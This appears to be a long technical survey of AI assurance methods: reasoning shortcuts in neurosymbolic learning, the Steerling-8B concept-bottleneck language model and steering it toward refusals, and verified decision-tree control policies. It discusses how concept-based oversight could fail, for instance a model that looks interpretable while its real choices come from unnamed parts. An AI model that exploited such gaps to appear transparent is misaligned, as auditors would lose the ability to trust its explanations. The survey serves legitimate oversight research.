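Because shortcuts depend on the rules and the data, developers can look for them before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces rsbench, a set of tasks with a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts by counting the solutions of a logical formula. The estimate is practical only if the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula becomes too large.

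In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) instead check whether the rules allow exactly one reading. In one of their examples, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight readings satisfy the rules if each image must get a different digit. Labelling the first image as 0 leaves two readings, and also labelling the second as 1 leaves only the correct one.

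Their procedure is exact, but they prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. By default, the procedure considers only one-to-one readings, so it would miss a network that merges two concepts, as the driving model merges pedestrians with red lights. Like the rsbench tool, it examines the task, so it can show that a shortcut is possible but not that a particular model has learned it.

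### Remedies

According to the benchmark suite, concept labels are the only general and sure way to avoid shortcuts. But in the worst case the labels must cover every combination of concepts, about two million for 21 yes/no concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify concepts in the others. Vision-language models can supply labels more cheaply, as in label-free bottlenecks, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that these models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

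A less laborious method is to label only a few examples of each concept and train the network to classify images by their similarity to those examples. According to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that this can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does. Their proof assumes that the concepts form separate clusters in the network's hidden state, which is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for crowded street scenes.

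Training one network on several tasks also helps, because its symbols then have to satisfy all the rules at once. In the 2023 experiments, models with semantic loss that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. When they learned to add and multiply the same pairs, they scored 100 and 99.8. But the second task must rule out the wrong readings that the first allows. In the overview's example, a network is trained on two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. If it is also trained on the products, 20 and 6, it can still swap 4 and 5 and get both the sum and the product right, so the overview is incorrect in stating that the products rule out every wrong reading.

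How developers connect the rules to the network also matters. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in one matrix that training signals can pass through, and conclude that such design choices are critical to reducing shortcuts.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) try to warn users about shortcuts instead of removing them. They train several concept networks, each of which must lead to correct decisions, and reward them for disagreeing about the concepts. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another might label both as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for these two concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the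 networks agree. The method improved the confidence estimates of three kinds of model on four datasets, including the driving data. Five to ten networks are usually enough. The method also helps developers decide which concepts to label first. Agreement does not prove that a concept is correct, though, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

A single network often cannot express this kind of doubt, because it treats its symbols as independent. When the true values in the "a differs from b" task are 1 and 0, the labels cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), so a well-calibrated model would give each a probability of 50%. But if a and b each independently have a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get 25%, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which produce the wrong label. The overview describes a 2026 method by van Krieken and colleagues that avoids this by filling in the concepts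 step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. It matched or beat the ensemble method in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and how well it recognised concepts in unfamiliar data.

Progress on realistic data has been slower. The August 2026 version of the overview compares ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving data: concept labels, labelled examples, logically inferred labels and spreading out the concept predictions. None of the four prevented all shortcuts. It is still unclear whether large general-purpose models have shortcuts in the same sense, because the theory assumes a separate concept network and fixed rules. The overview cites a related failure in which language models that write programs to solve a task invent poorly grounded symbols and still get accurate answers.

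### What a proof about the whole system covers

A verifier can analyse the network and the logic layer together, so that its guarantee covers the real network as well as the rules. Suppose it proves that, for every small change to a given photograph, the probability r of "red light" stays between 0.85 and 0.95 and the probability p of "pedestrian" stays between 0 and 0.1. The probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), which rises with both r and p, so it stays between 0.85 and 0.955. The car therefore stops for every permitted version of the photograph.

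The bounds become looser when the verifier treats related quantities as unrelated, as also happens inside the network. If p and q are the probabilities that a and b equal 1, the probability that they differ is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For p between 0.8 and 1 and q between 0 and 0.2, the true minimum is 0.68, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a lower bound of 0.64.

The network has to be small enough for current verifiers (at most 138 million parameters in the 2026 competition). Many concept networks are much smaller. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a standard image network with about 11 million parameters to predict 11 concepts, although it tested the network's robustness and did not prove it. Even at that size, a proof may fail if the permitted changes to the image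 are too large.

The other limit is logical reasoning, because a long list of concepts has too many combinations to check one by one. Developers can often compile the rules into a compact circuit that avoids listing the combinations, though Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially. Some methods, such as BEAVER, instead compute bounds that tighten over time and remain valid whenever the user stops the computation.

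A robustness proof does not rule out a shortcut, however large the system. The calculation above works equally well if the photograph shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. It proves that the decision stays the same near that photograph, but the network may still be using the wrong concepts to reach it. Richards and colleagues found that models with shortcuts were easier to attack than others of similar accuracy, so poor robustness may be a warning sign.

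A specification can also mention concepts directly, for example "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". Pixels do not come with such labels, so the verifier needs a trained network to define "pedestrian", and what it proves is that the car stops whenever that network detects one. If the network labels all pedestrians as red lights, the statement is true of every image because its condition never applies. A separately trained pedestrian detector would make the proof more informative, but the proof would then depend on that detector's accuracy. (A run-time shield that relies on the same symbols has the same weakness.)

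Proof-carrying code, an older idea from software security, could make such proofs easier to trust. A supplier delivers a program with a proof that it meets a specification, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. In a neurosymbolic version, the proof would cover the network, the rules and the connection between them. The customer would not have to trust the supplier's verifier, but would still have to judge whether "pedestrian" in the specification refers to actual pedestrians.

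### Querying the network and revising its rules

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues propose a cycle in which people query a trained network in logic, revise the rules in light of the answers and train the revised rules back into the network. With a logic tensor network, for example, the answer to a query is the degree to which a statement holds across the data.

The query "Every scene with a pedestrian leads to a stop" would get a high score on the driving model, for the same reason that the proof succeeds. "No scene has both a red and a green light" is more revealing, because it fails when a pedestrian steps out in front of a green light and the network outputs "red light". An expert could then add the second statement as a rule and retrain the network. The overview suggests the same rule as a way to separate the concepts of pedestrian and red light, but lists no test of rule editing on any of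 its benchmarks.

The new rule would not remove the shortcut completely. In a scene with a pedestrian and no green light, the network could still output "red light" without breaking any rule. To find the remaining errors, someone has to check the network's symbols against images that people have labeled.

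## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with named concepts

Concept bottlenecks for images rely on people to label the training pictures. People can't label all the text used to train a general language model, which runs to trillions of tokens on almost every subject. The company Guide Labs had AI models label the text instead. It then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to express its predictions partly in terms of 33,732 named concepts.

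Earlier concept bottlenecks for language were much narrower. Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented CB-LLM in 2025, with a path for information outside the named concepts running beside the concept layer. Gao and colleagues explain that adversarial training removes information about the concepts from that path, so the model has to use the named ones. But the concepts suited single tasks. In their June 2026 technical report on Steerling, Madsen and colleagues write that the concepts for a collection of news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. A model can sort articles using these categories, but they are too limited for writing articles.

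Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February post announcing the model, says the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. Tracing tokens to concepts matters most for oversight, and it depends on how the concepts are labeled.

### How Atlas labels the training text

To build a labelling system called Atlas, Guide Labs first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of very roughly 150 to 256 tokens each. Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote tags for each chunk, such as "video games" or "informational guide". This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates.

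A clustering program then sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 groups. Mistral Small rated how well each group held together, and Guide Labs discarded the lowest-rated groups, about 17,000 in all. Mistral Small named the rest, and several rounds of merging left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels from fixed lists: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for alignment. Finally, it trained a small, fast model to predict all these labels and ran it on more than a trillion tokens of text.

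The labels became less accurate with each step. Mistral Small scored how strongly each label applied to its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the fast model's predictions, which Steerling learned from, 2.94. A score of 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means a tangential connection, which Madsen and colleagues still count as a success. Mistral Small had written the tags and names it was judging, but it doesn't seem to have been lenient, since people who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

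Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say that the library mostly describes what documents are about. This makes it less useful for oversight than its size suggests. A concept learned from documents can mark text about deception, even when the model is writing honestly, but might not activate when the model deceives someone about a train timetable.

### The human study of concept names

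A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless group of words, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label. If "serve" makes up 1% of the words in chunks labelled "tennis" and 0.01% of words overall, it is 100 times as common in those chunks, so it ranks high.

Nine annotators saw only these words, wrote their own name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were positive, 27% borderline and 17% negative, meaning the annotator found the list incoherent or noisy.

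Eight annotators then rated names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the annotators were not approving everything. This is good evidence that Mistral Small names a list of words at least as well as a person does. However, the study covered 0.1% of the library, and because the words came from the labelled text, it tested the labels and not what Steerling learned from them.

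### From the hidden state to the next token

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling, a diffusion model, instead starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, beginning with the position where it is most confident. Because blanks appeared throughout its training, Guide Labs can also use them to estimate how much a word in the prompt matters, by measuring how the output changes between a blank and the actual word.

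For each position, 32 ordinary transformer layers (the backbone) produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. A standard model's output layer turns h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary, but Steerling first splits h into three parts. One small network, the known head, gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. Another, the unknown head, does the same for 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model develops during training. Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, which is multiplied by the concept's activation. Adding up the results for the named concepts gives the named part, k̂, and adding up those for the unlabeled concepts gives the unnamed part, û. The remainder is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.

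The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for y, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The final version of Steerling uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per position, so a person could read the whole sum.

Suppose the model is filling the blank in "The court ___ the appeal". With invented numbers, and only a few active concepts, the scores for two candidates might be:

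| Part | Activation | Adds to "granted" | Adds to "denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: appeals procedure | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
| Named: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Unnamed concept A | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Unnamed concept B | 0.8 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 | 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 |
| Residual | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | 2.0 |

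A difference of 1.5 makes "granted" about 4.5 times as likely as "denied". The named concepts supply most of the score for "granted", and they correctly show that the model is writing formally about an appeal. But they add the same 2.1 to both words, so the whole preference for "granted" comes from unnamed concept A and the residual. This will often happen with concepts that describe topics, because they raise the scores of all the words that suit the subject, while an auditor usually wants to know why the model chose one of those words over another.

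### Training the concept layer

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss rewards correct guesses for the blanks. The concept loss compares the activations of the named concepts with the Atlas labels. Because Atlas labels whole chunks, the known head's activations for single tokens are first combined into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk. For example, if a concept has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three positions, this probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.6.

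A reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts would not account for. An independence loss penalizes the head for duplicating information in the named concepts.

Steerling's low concept loss, 0.002, is little evidence that the model detects concepts well. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight per chunk in its held-out test. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs also reports a more informative result, 96.2% on a standard measure of how well the model ranks text with a concept above text without it, where guessing gives 50%.

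Guide Labs also used the labels to limit leakage. Early in training, it always replaced the predicted named part with one computed from the Atlas labels, much as independent training does for image bottlenecks. Over the first half of the main training run, it lowered the share of replacements to 50%. It tested this floor on a smaller model, using Mistral Small to rate how well the words that each concept promotes most strongly fit its name. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 with the 50% floor, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero.

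The labels are not available when people use the model, so Guide Labs reduced their share to zero during the last 150 billion tokens of training. From then on, the language-modelling loss shaped the activations directly, as it did in the jointly trained image models, where this encouraged leakage. The names still fit the concepts on average, with a rating of 3.77. But this rating only covers the words that a concept promotes, and an activation can promote the right words while also carrying extra information.

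### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much the model uses its concepts by calculating what they call concept contribution. They add the absolute values of the three parts of a token's score, then divide the sum for the named and unnamed parts by that total. For "granted" in the example, this is (2.1 + 0.8) / (2.1 + 0.8 + 0.6), or 83%. Steerling's average is 87.6%, or 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

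This total combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named share can't be calculated from it. In the example, the named share is 60%. If the named concepts had added 0.1 and the unnamed ones 2.8, the named share would be 3%, but the concept contribution would still be 83%. For Steerling, the total alone is compatible with any named share from zero to 87.6%.

Guide Labs' smaller trials suggest that the unnamed concepts account for a fair share of the total. Compressing their vectors to save memory lowered the total from about 90% to 80%, although the named concepts did not change. The training method also suggests this, since the reconstruction loss assigns the unknown head everything the labels miss.

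The measure can also exaggerate the concept contribution because it ignores signs. If the named part added 5 to a score, the unnamed part subtracted 5, and the residual was 0.6, the first two would cancel out and the residual would determine the result. The measure would still put the concept contribution at 94%.

People can try to name the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists the words each one promotes and identifies concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, most unnamed concepts scored about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. Naming concepts this way can be useful, but it requires interpreting a trained network from the outside, which named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

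*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Later trials showed why Guide Labs put the residual back. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four options per question, a small model scored about 31% without a residual and about 36% with one. The finished Steerling depends less on the residual, and Guide Labs reports that removing it has only a small effect on several benchmarks. A more informative test for an overseer would remove the unnamed concepts too.

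### What the exact sum covers

The split of each score is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Random vectors with random activations would give an equally exact sum. Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, they randomly dropped the residual during training.

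An exact sum does allow exact predictions about small edits. In the example, setting "appeals procedure" to zero lowers the score of "granted" by 1.8, provided the editor keeps the residual at its old value. Recomputing the residual would cancel the change. The same arithmetic holds for every input, so it is a guarantee, but it covers only the last step of the computation for a single position. Once the model fills in a different word, the backbone processes the changed text and all later scores can change.

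The sum also doesn't explain how the backbone computed h. If the concept "fraud" is active while the model assesses an invoice, the activation doesn't show whether a duplicated number or just a foreign name triggered it. The reasoning that an auditor most wants to inspect may happen in the backbone, before the concept layer.

Madsen and colleagues define interpretability as a targeted guarantee for particular questions about an output, not a claim about every neuron or attention head. On the page that accompanies the technical report, they say that Steerling is "not a fully transparent model". Their definition requires that the concepts take part in the computation, that the concepts' contributions predict the effect of edits, that the model has been trained on edits of that kind, that the concepts' names are accurate, and that the concepts account for a stated share of the output. The exact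 sum meets the first two requirements at the last layer, but it doesn't make the names accurate.

The separation between named and unnamed concepts is weaker than the word "independence" suggests, because the independence loss detects only linear relationships. The two could share information nonlinearly without affecting the loss. For example, a quantity that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often completely determines its square, yet their covariance is zero, so the loss would be zero too. Even the linear measure got worse when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, rising from 1.55 to 2.86. It also compares only the named part as a whole with the unnamed part, so it cannot detect a single named concept that carries information beyond its name.

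### What the concepts cost as models grow

To test whether named concepts make a model less capable, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of these four families, they trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets and fitted curves to the results. They conclude that the concepts reduce capability by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

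Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists span a narrower range. Models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest budget in the study, and Guide Labs did not report a matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts. Any estimate of the penalty from adding concepts at Steerling's size is therefore an extrapolation.

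Extrapolating from small models predicted Steerling's overall performance reasonably well. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats per token, and the actual loss was 2.72. This 0.11-nat gap means the model gave the correct token, on average, about 10% less probability than predicted. A simpler curve, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, missed by 0.47 nats.

The effect of concepts on loss at very large scale is much less certain. For diffusion models, the fitted loss with unlimited compute and data is 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them. Taken literally, these estimates imply that concepts would make very large models better, but the data hardly constrain the second estimate, whose 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47. According to the paper, the concept layer also distorts the results for the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters.

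They fitted curves to the interpretability measures as well, once using total compute alone and once using model size and amount of data separately. The two methods give rather different predictions for Steerling:

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Fit between concepts and names, 1–5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
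| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Madsen and colleagues note that the independence loss was better than predicted. This is true under the first method, but under the second the loss was about two and a half times the predicted value. The methods also give different forecasts for the residual. Under the first, concept contribution approaches 100% as compute grows, though the interval reaches down to 85%. Under the second, it levels off at about 86%, with an interval of 85% to 88%, so every larger model would keep a substantial residual. The second method fits the small models more closely, so the claim that interpretability keeps improving with scale is weakest for concept contribution, the measure that matters most here.

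The concept layer adds relatively few parameters. The known head and the table of vectors each hold 4,096 numbers per named concept, or about 276 million in total for the whole library. With the unknown head included, the concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling, and it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model with the same library. But a larger model might need more concepts, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. A million named concepts in the present design would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling has now, unless Guide Labs compressed their vectors as it did for the unnamed concepts.

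Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, which is the basis for the claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of them. Steerling beats Meta's LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) but is far behind LLaDA 8B (61.8%), although both used about twice its compute. LLaDA is the more informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model. The gap between them grows after instruction training, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and LLaDA 54.7%. Differences in training data and methods could explain much of this gap, so it can't all be attributed to the concepts. All six comparison models were available by early 2025 and are far weaker than today's frontier models, which the study doesn't include.

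### Steering with trained concept vectors

Guide Labs tested whether concepts influence the model's behaviour by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state at every blank position, from a chosen layer onwards. Many researchers steer ordinary models in a similar way, but they have to estimate the vector from examples after training. In Steerling, the vector is already one of the model's parameters.

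This did not work reliably at first. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, stayed inactive however strongly the researchers added their vectors, because the model's training had not included such additions. Guide Labs then ran four short training phases in which it added vectors and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and for producing words typical of it.

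For 72 random concepts, Mistral Small scored each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

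Steered text expresses the concept more strongly than prompted text but reads worse, and the two methods are about equal overall. The prompt result comes from the model before the extra training. The experiment shows that the vectors have the intended effect on the text, which is stronger evidence than a list of promoted words that the names are accurate, but it doesn't establish that the model relied on a concept in any particular unsteered reply.

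Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied steering to safety. On prompts that asked for harmful content, such as instructions for weapons, the share of harmful replies fell from 80% to 29%. That is a large drop for a model without safety training, but the steered model is still far from safe. The experiment is limited evidence about auditing because it combined suppressing harmful concepts with a second technique, which copies the pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model. This can produce a refusal even if nobody has identified the concepts behind the harmful reply. The post compares only rates of harmful replies, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the same override would block. Guide Labs says that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

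The same post presents training documents that resemble a harmful reply as the reply's sources. But a search program finds these documents by similarity, and in the technical report, Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the documents caused the output.

### Outside scrutiny

Guide Labs carried out all of these measurements itself. A short early forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, did not test the model. It compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers normally train after the model to identify its features. The post objects to training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it, because the model might then look interpretable while its concepts had no effect on its decisions.

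The extreme version of this worry is ruled out because, in the last layer, an active concept changes the scores of all the words its vector favours or disfavours. A milder version remains plausible, in which the backbone determines the chosen word and the named concepts mainly reflect its topic. Because Guide Labs has released the weights, outside researchers can check this by calculating the named concepts' share of each word's score, and their share of the difference in score between the chosen word and its closest rival.

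## Replacing a control policy with a verified decision tree

Steerling and the models described before it keep a trained network in use, which limits what anyone can prove about them. For small control tasks, developers can instead train a simple decision tree to imitate a trained network, verify the tree and deploy it in the network's place.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each state of its surroundings to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree, which compares one input at a time with a threshold (for example, "is the pole tilting by more than 0.02?") until it reaches a leaf that names the action.

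Decision trees are easy to verify but hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network instead. On cart-pole, where the controller pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright, VIPER's trees earned the maximum reward of 200. A method that trained trees without a network to imitate reached 104 after 200,000 practice runs.

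### How VIPER trains the tree

The simplest way to imitate a network is to record its actions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will sometimes make a mistake and reach a state that the network never reached, so the tree has no example to follow there. VIPER therefore collects examples in rounds. The network controls the first round, and the current tree controls each later one. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the earlier ones, and fits a new tree. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best in tests. For the Atari game Pong, this took 80 rounds of ten games.

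An older algorithm, DAgger, works in the same way but treats all mistakes alike. VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and let V(s) be the total for the network's own choice. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

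Suppose 100 examples come from just two states, with these invented values:

| State | Examples | Q for left | Q for right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 90 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Ball about to land on the right | 10 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Suppose 90 of 100 examples come from a state where the network goes left, and 10 from a state where it goes right. The wrong action loses 1 point of reward in the first state and 80 in the second. A very small tree may have to choose the same action in both states. Without weights, it chooses left, which matches the network in 90 examples but loses 10 × 80 = 800 points. If each example is weighted by the reward a wrong action would lose, left counts for 90 × 1 = 90 and right for 10 × 80 = 800, so the tree chooses right. It then matches the network in only 10 examples but loses only 90 points. Fidelity, which measures how often the tree agrees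 with the network, is therefore a poor measure of a tree that will replace the network.

Before fitting each tree, VIPER samples training examples in proportion to their weights. It needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to play Atari Pong perfectly, whereas DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues proved that weighting improves worst-case performance, but their proof assumes a kind of training that decision trees don't allow, so the evidence for trees is experimental. When a network outputs action probabilities instead of values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities. The weight then reflects how much more probable the network's chosen action is than the alternatives, which may differ from how much a mistake would harm performance.

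### Turning a tree into constraints

Each leaf of a decision tree specifies a fixed action. If the environment follows linear rules, the next state is a linear function of the current one, and a solver can analyze all states at once.

Imagine a ball that falls straight down and lands after three steps. The paddle moves one unit per step and reaches two units to either side of its centre. Let d be the distance from the centre of the paddle to the ball, positive when the ball is to the right. The tree asks one question, whether d is greater than 0, and moves right if so and left if not. To check that the paddle catches every ball that starts within four units, a verifier writes down the conditions for a miss:

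- d₀ lies between −4 and 4;
- at each step, if dₜ > 0 then dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 1, and if dₜ ≤ 0 then dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + 1;
- d₃ is greater than 2 or less than −2.

The solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions. There are none, because d₃ always ends up between −1 and 1. This proves that the paddle catches the ball from every starting distance in the range. If the ball could start six units away, the solver could return d₀ = 6, which leads to d₃ = 3, as a counterexample that a developer can replay.

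Bastani and colleagues verified a decision tree for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. Bounces add cases, but the rules remain linear within each case. The researchers wanted a proof for games of any length, so they checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each return, so the tree never loses. The proof assumes that the ball's vertical speed stays between 1 and 2 units per step.

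### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Tree size (nodes) | Reward, tree | Reward, teacher | Property proved | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses (after a repair) | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | 200 | not reported | Settles when it starts near upright | 3.9 s |
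| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Same action near five given states | under 3 s each |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None | – |

In simplified Pong, the solver first found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had just played perfectly in 50 test games, so testing alone would probably have missed this. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, an extra question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action, and a paddle one unit longer. With either one, the solver proved that the tree never loses. (The longer paddle changes the game and not the policy, which may be harder to arrange for a real machine.)

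A controller can keep a pole from falling without ever bringing it to rest, and neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. To prove stability, they looked for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the upright position and falls along every path that starts nearby. The solver found one that covers all states within 0.03 of upright on each of the four inputs. Both cart-pole proofs use approximations of the physics, a linear one for the 10-step result and a more accurate polynomial for stability.

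For Atari Pong, they could prove only robustness to small changes in the inputs, but this allowed a comparison with a network. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### Why the tree has to be deployed

All of these proofs are about trees. If the tree controls the machine, the proof requires no assumptions about the network that taught it, which could be badly trained or even contain a deliberate flaw. In simplified Pong, the original network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it made others.

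Developers who keep the network lose this advantage. They can verify it directly, using methods that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews, or rely on its similarity to the tree, as Farooq and Iqbal (2026) do in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Farooq and Iqbal trained trees to imitate the networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones, and calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision for the trees. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. At that level of agreement, the bound on violations from the opening section exceeds 100% over a 200-step flight, so the proof for the trees guarantees nothing about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks and found that their safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. This is useful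 evidence, but the same simulations would have measured the networks' collision rate without any trees.

### What the method requires

VIPER's trees take numerical features as input rather than images. In Atari Pong, these included the position and speed of the ball, which Bastani and colleagues had chosen and extracted from the screen. If the extraction is wrong, the proof applies to a state the game isn't in. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work on games often assumes that a trained network will find the objects on the screen. The system then depends on an unverified network again, as a concept bottleneck does.

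The verifier also needs a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they used the simplified game to prove that a tree never loses. They argue that both requirements are reasonable, since any proof about behaviour needs a model in terms of positions and speeds, and engineers have such models for most robots. That is fair for a robot arm, but nobody has an accurate model of how pedestrians behave on a busy street.

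Large trees are also hard to read. An auditor can trace any single decision in a 769-node tree, but according to the 2024 paper, people cannot work through the calculations of a deep tree themselves. Assurance for such a tree comes from the solver rather than inspection.

### Longer proofs for cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues proved that the cart-pole stays up for 10 steps, although an episode lasted 200. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested whether such short proofs are enough. They used VIPER to train 21 new cart-pole trees and tried to verify that each would keep the pole nearly upright and the cart on its track for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of the trees they found actual starting states that lead to failure. The three trees with the highest rewards had all passed the 10-step check. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so ordinary testing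 would almost certainly miss its failures.

The verifier tracks boxes of states instead of single states. At each step it splits every box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree assigns one action to each piece, and then uses the laws of motion to compute where each piece goes. If a piece leaves the safe region, the verifier traces it back several steps, and half of the next training episodes start from there. Newer training methods allowed the trees in this experiment to learn by reinforcement learning without a network to imitate.

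With this extra training, the average number of steps that König and colleagues could verify rose from 64 to at least 93. The same amount of training from ordinary starting states raised it to at least 85. No tree could be verified for all 200 steps, mostly because there were too many boxes to fit in the computer's memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. They also tested a simpler task, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It has two inputs, position and speed, compared with four for cart-pole. In 53 of 60 runs, the result was a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start.

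### Programs instead of trees

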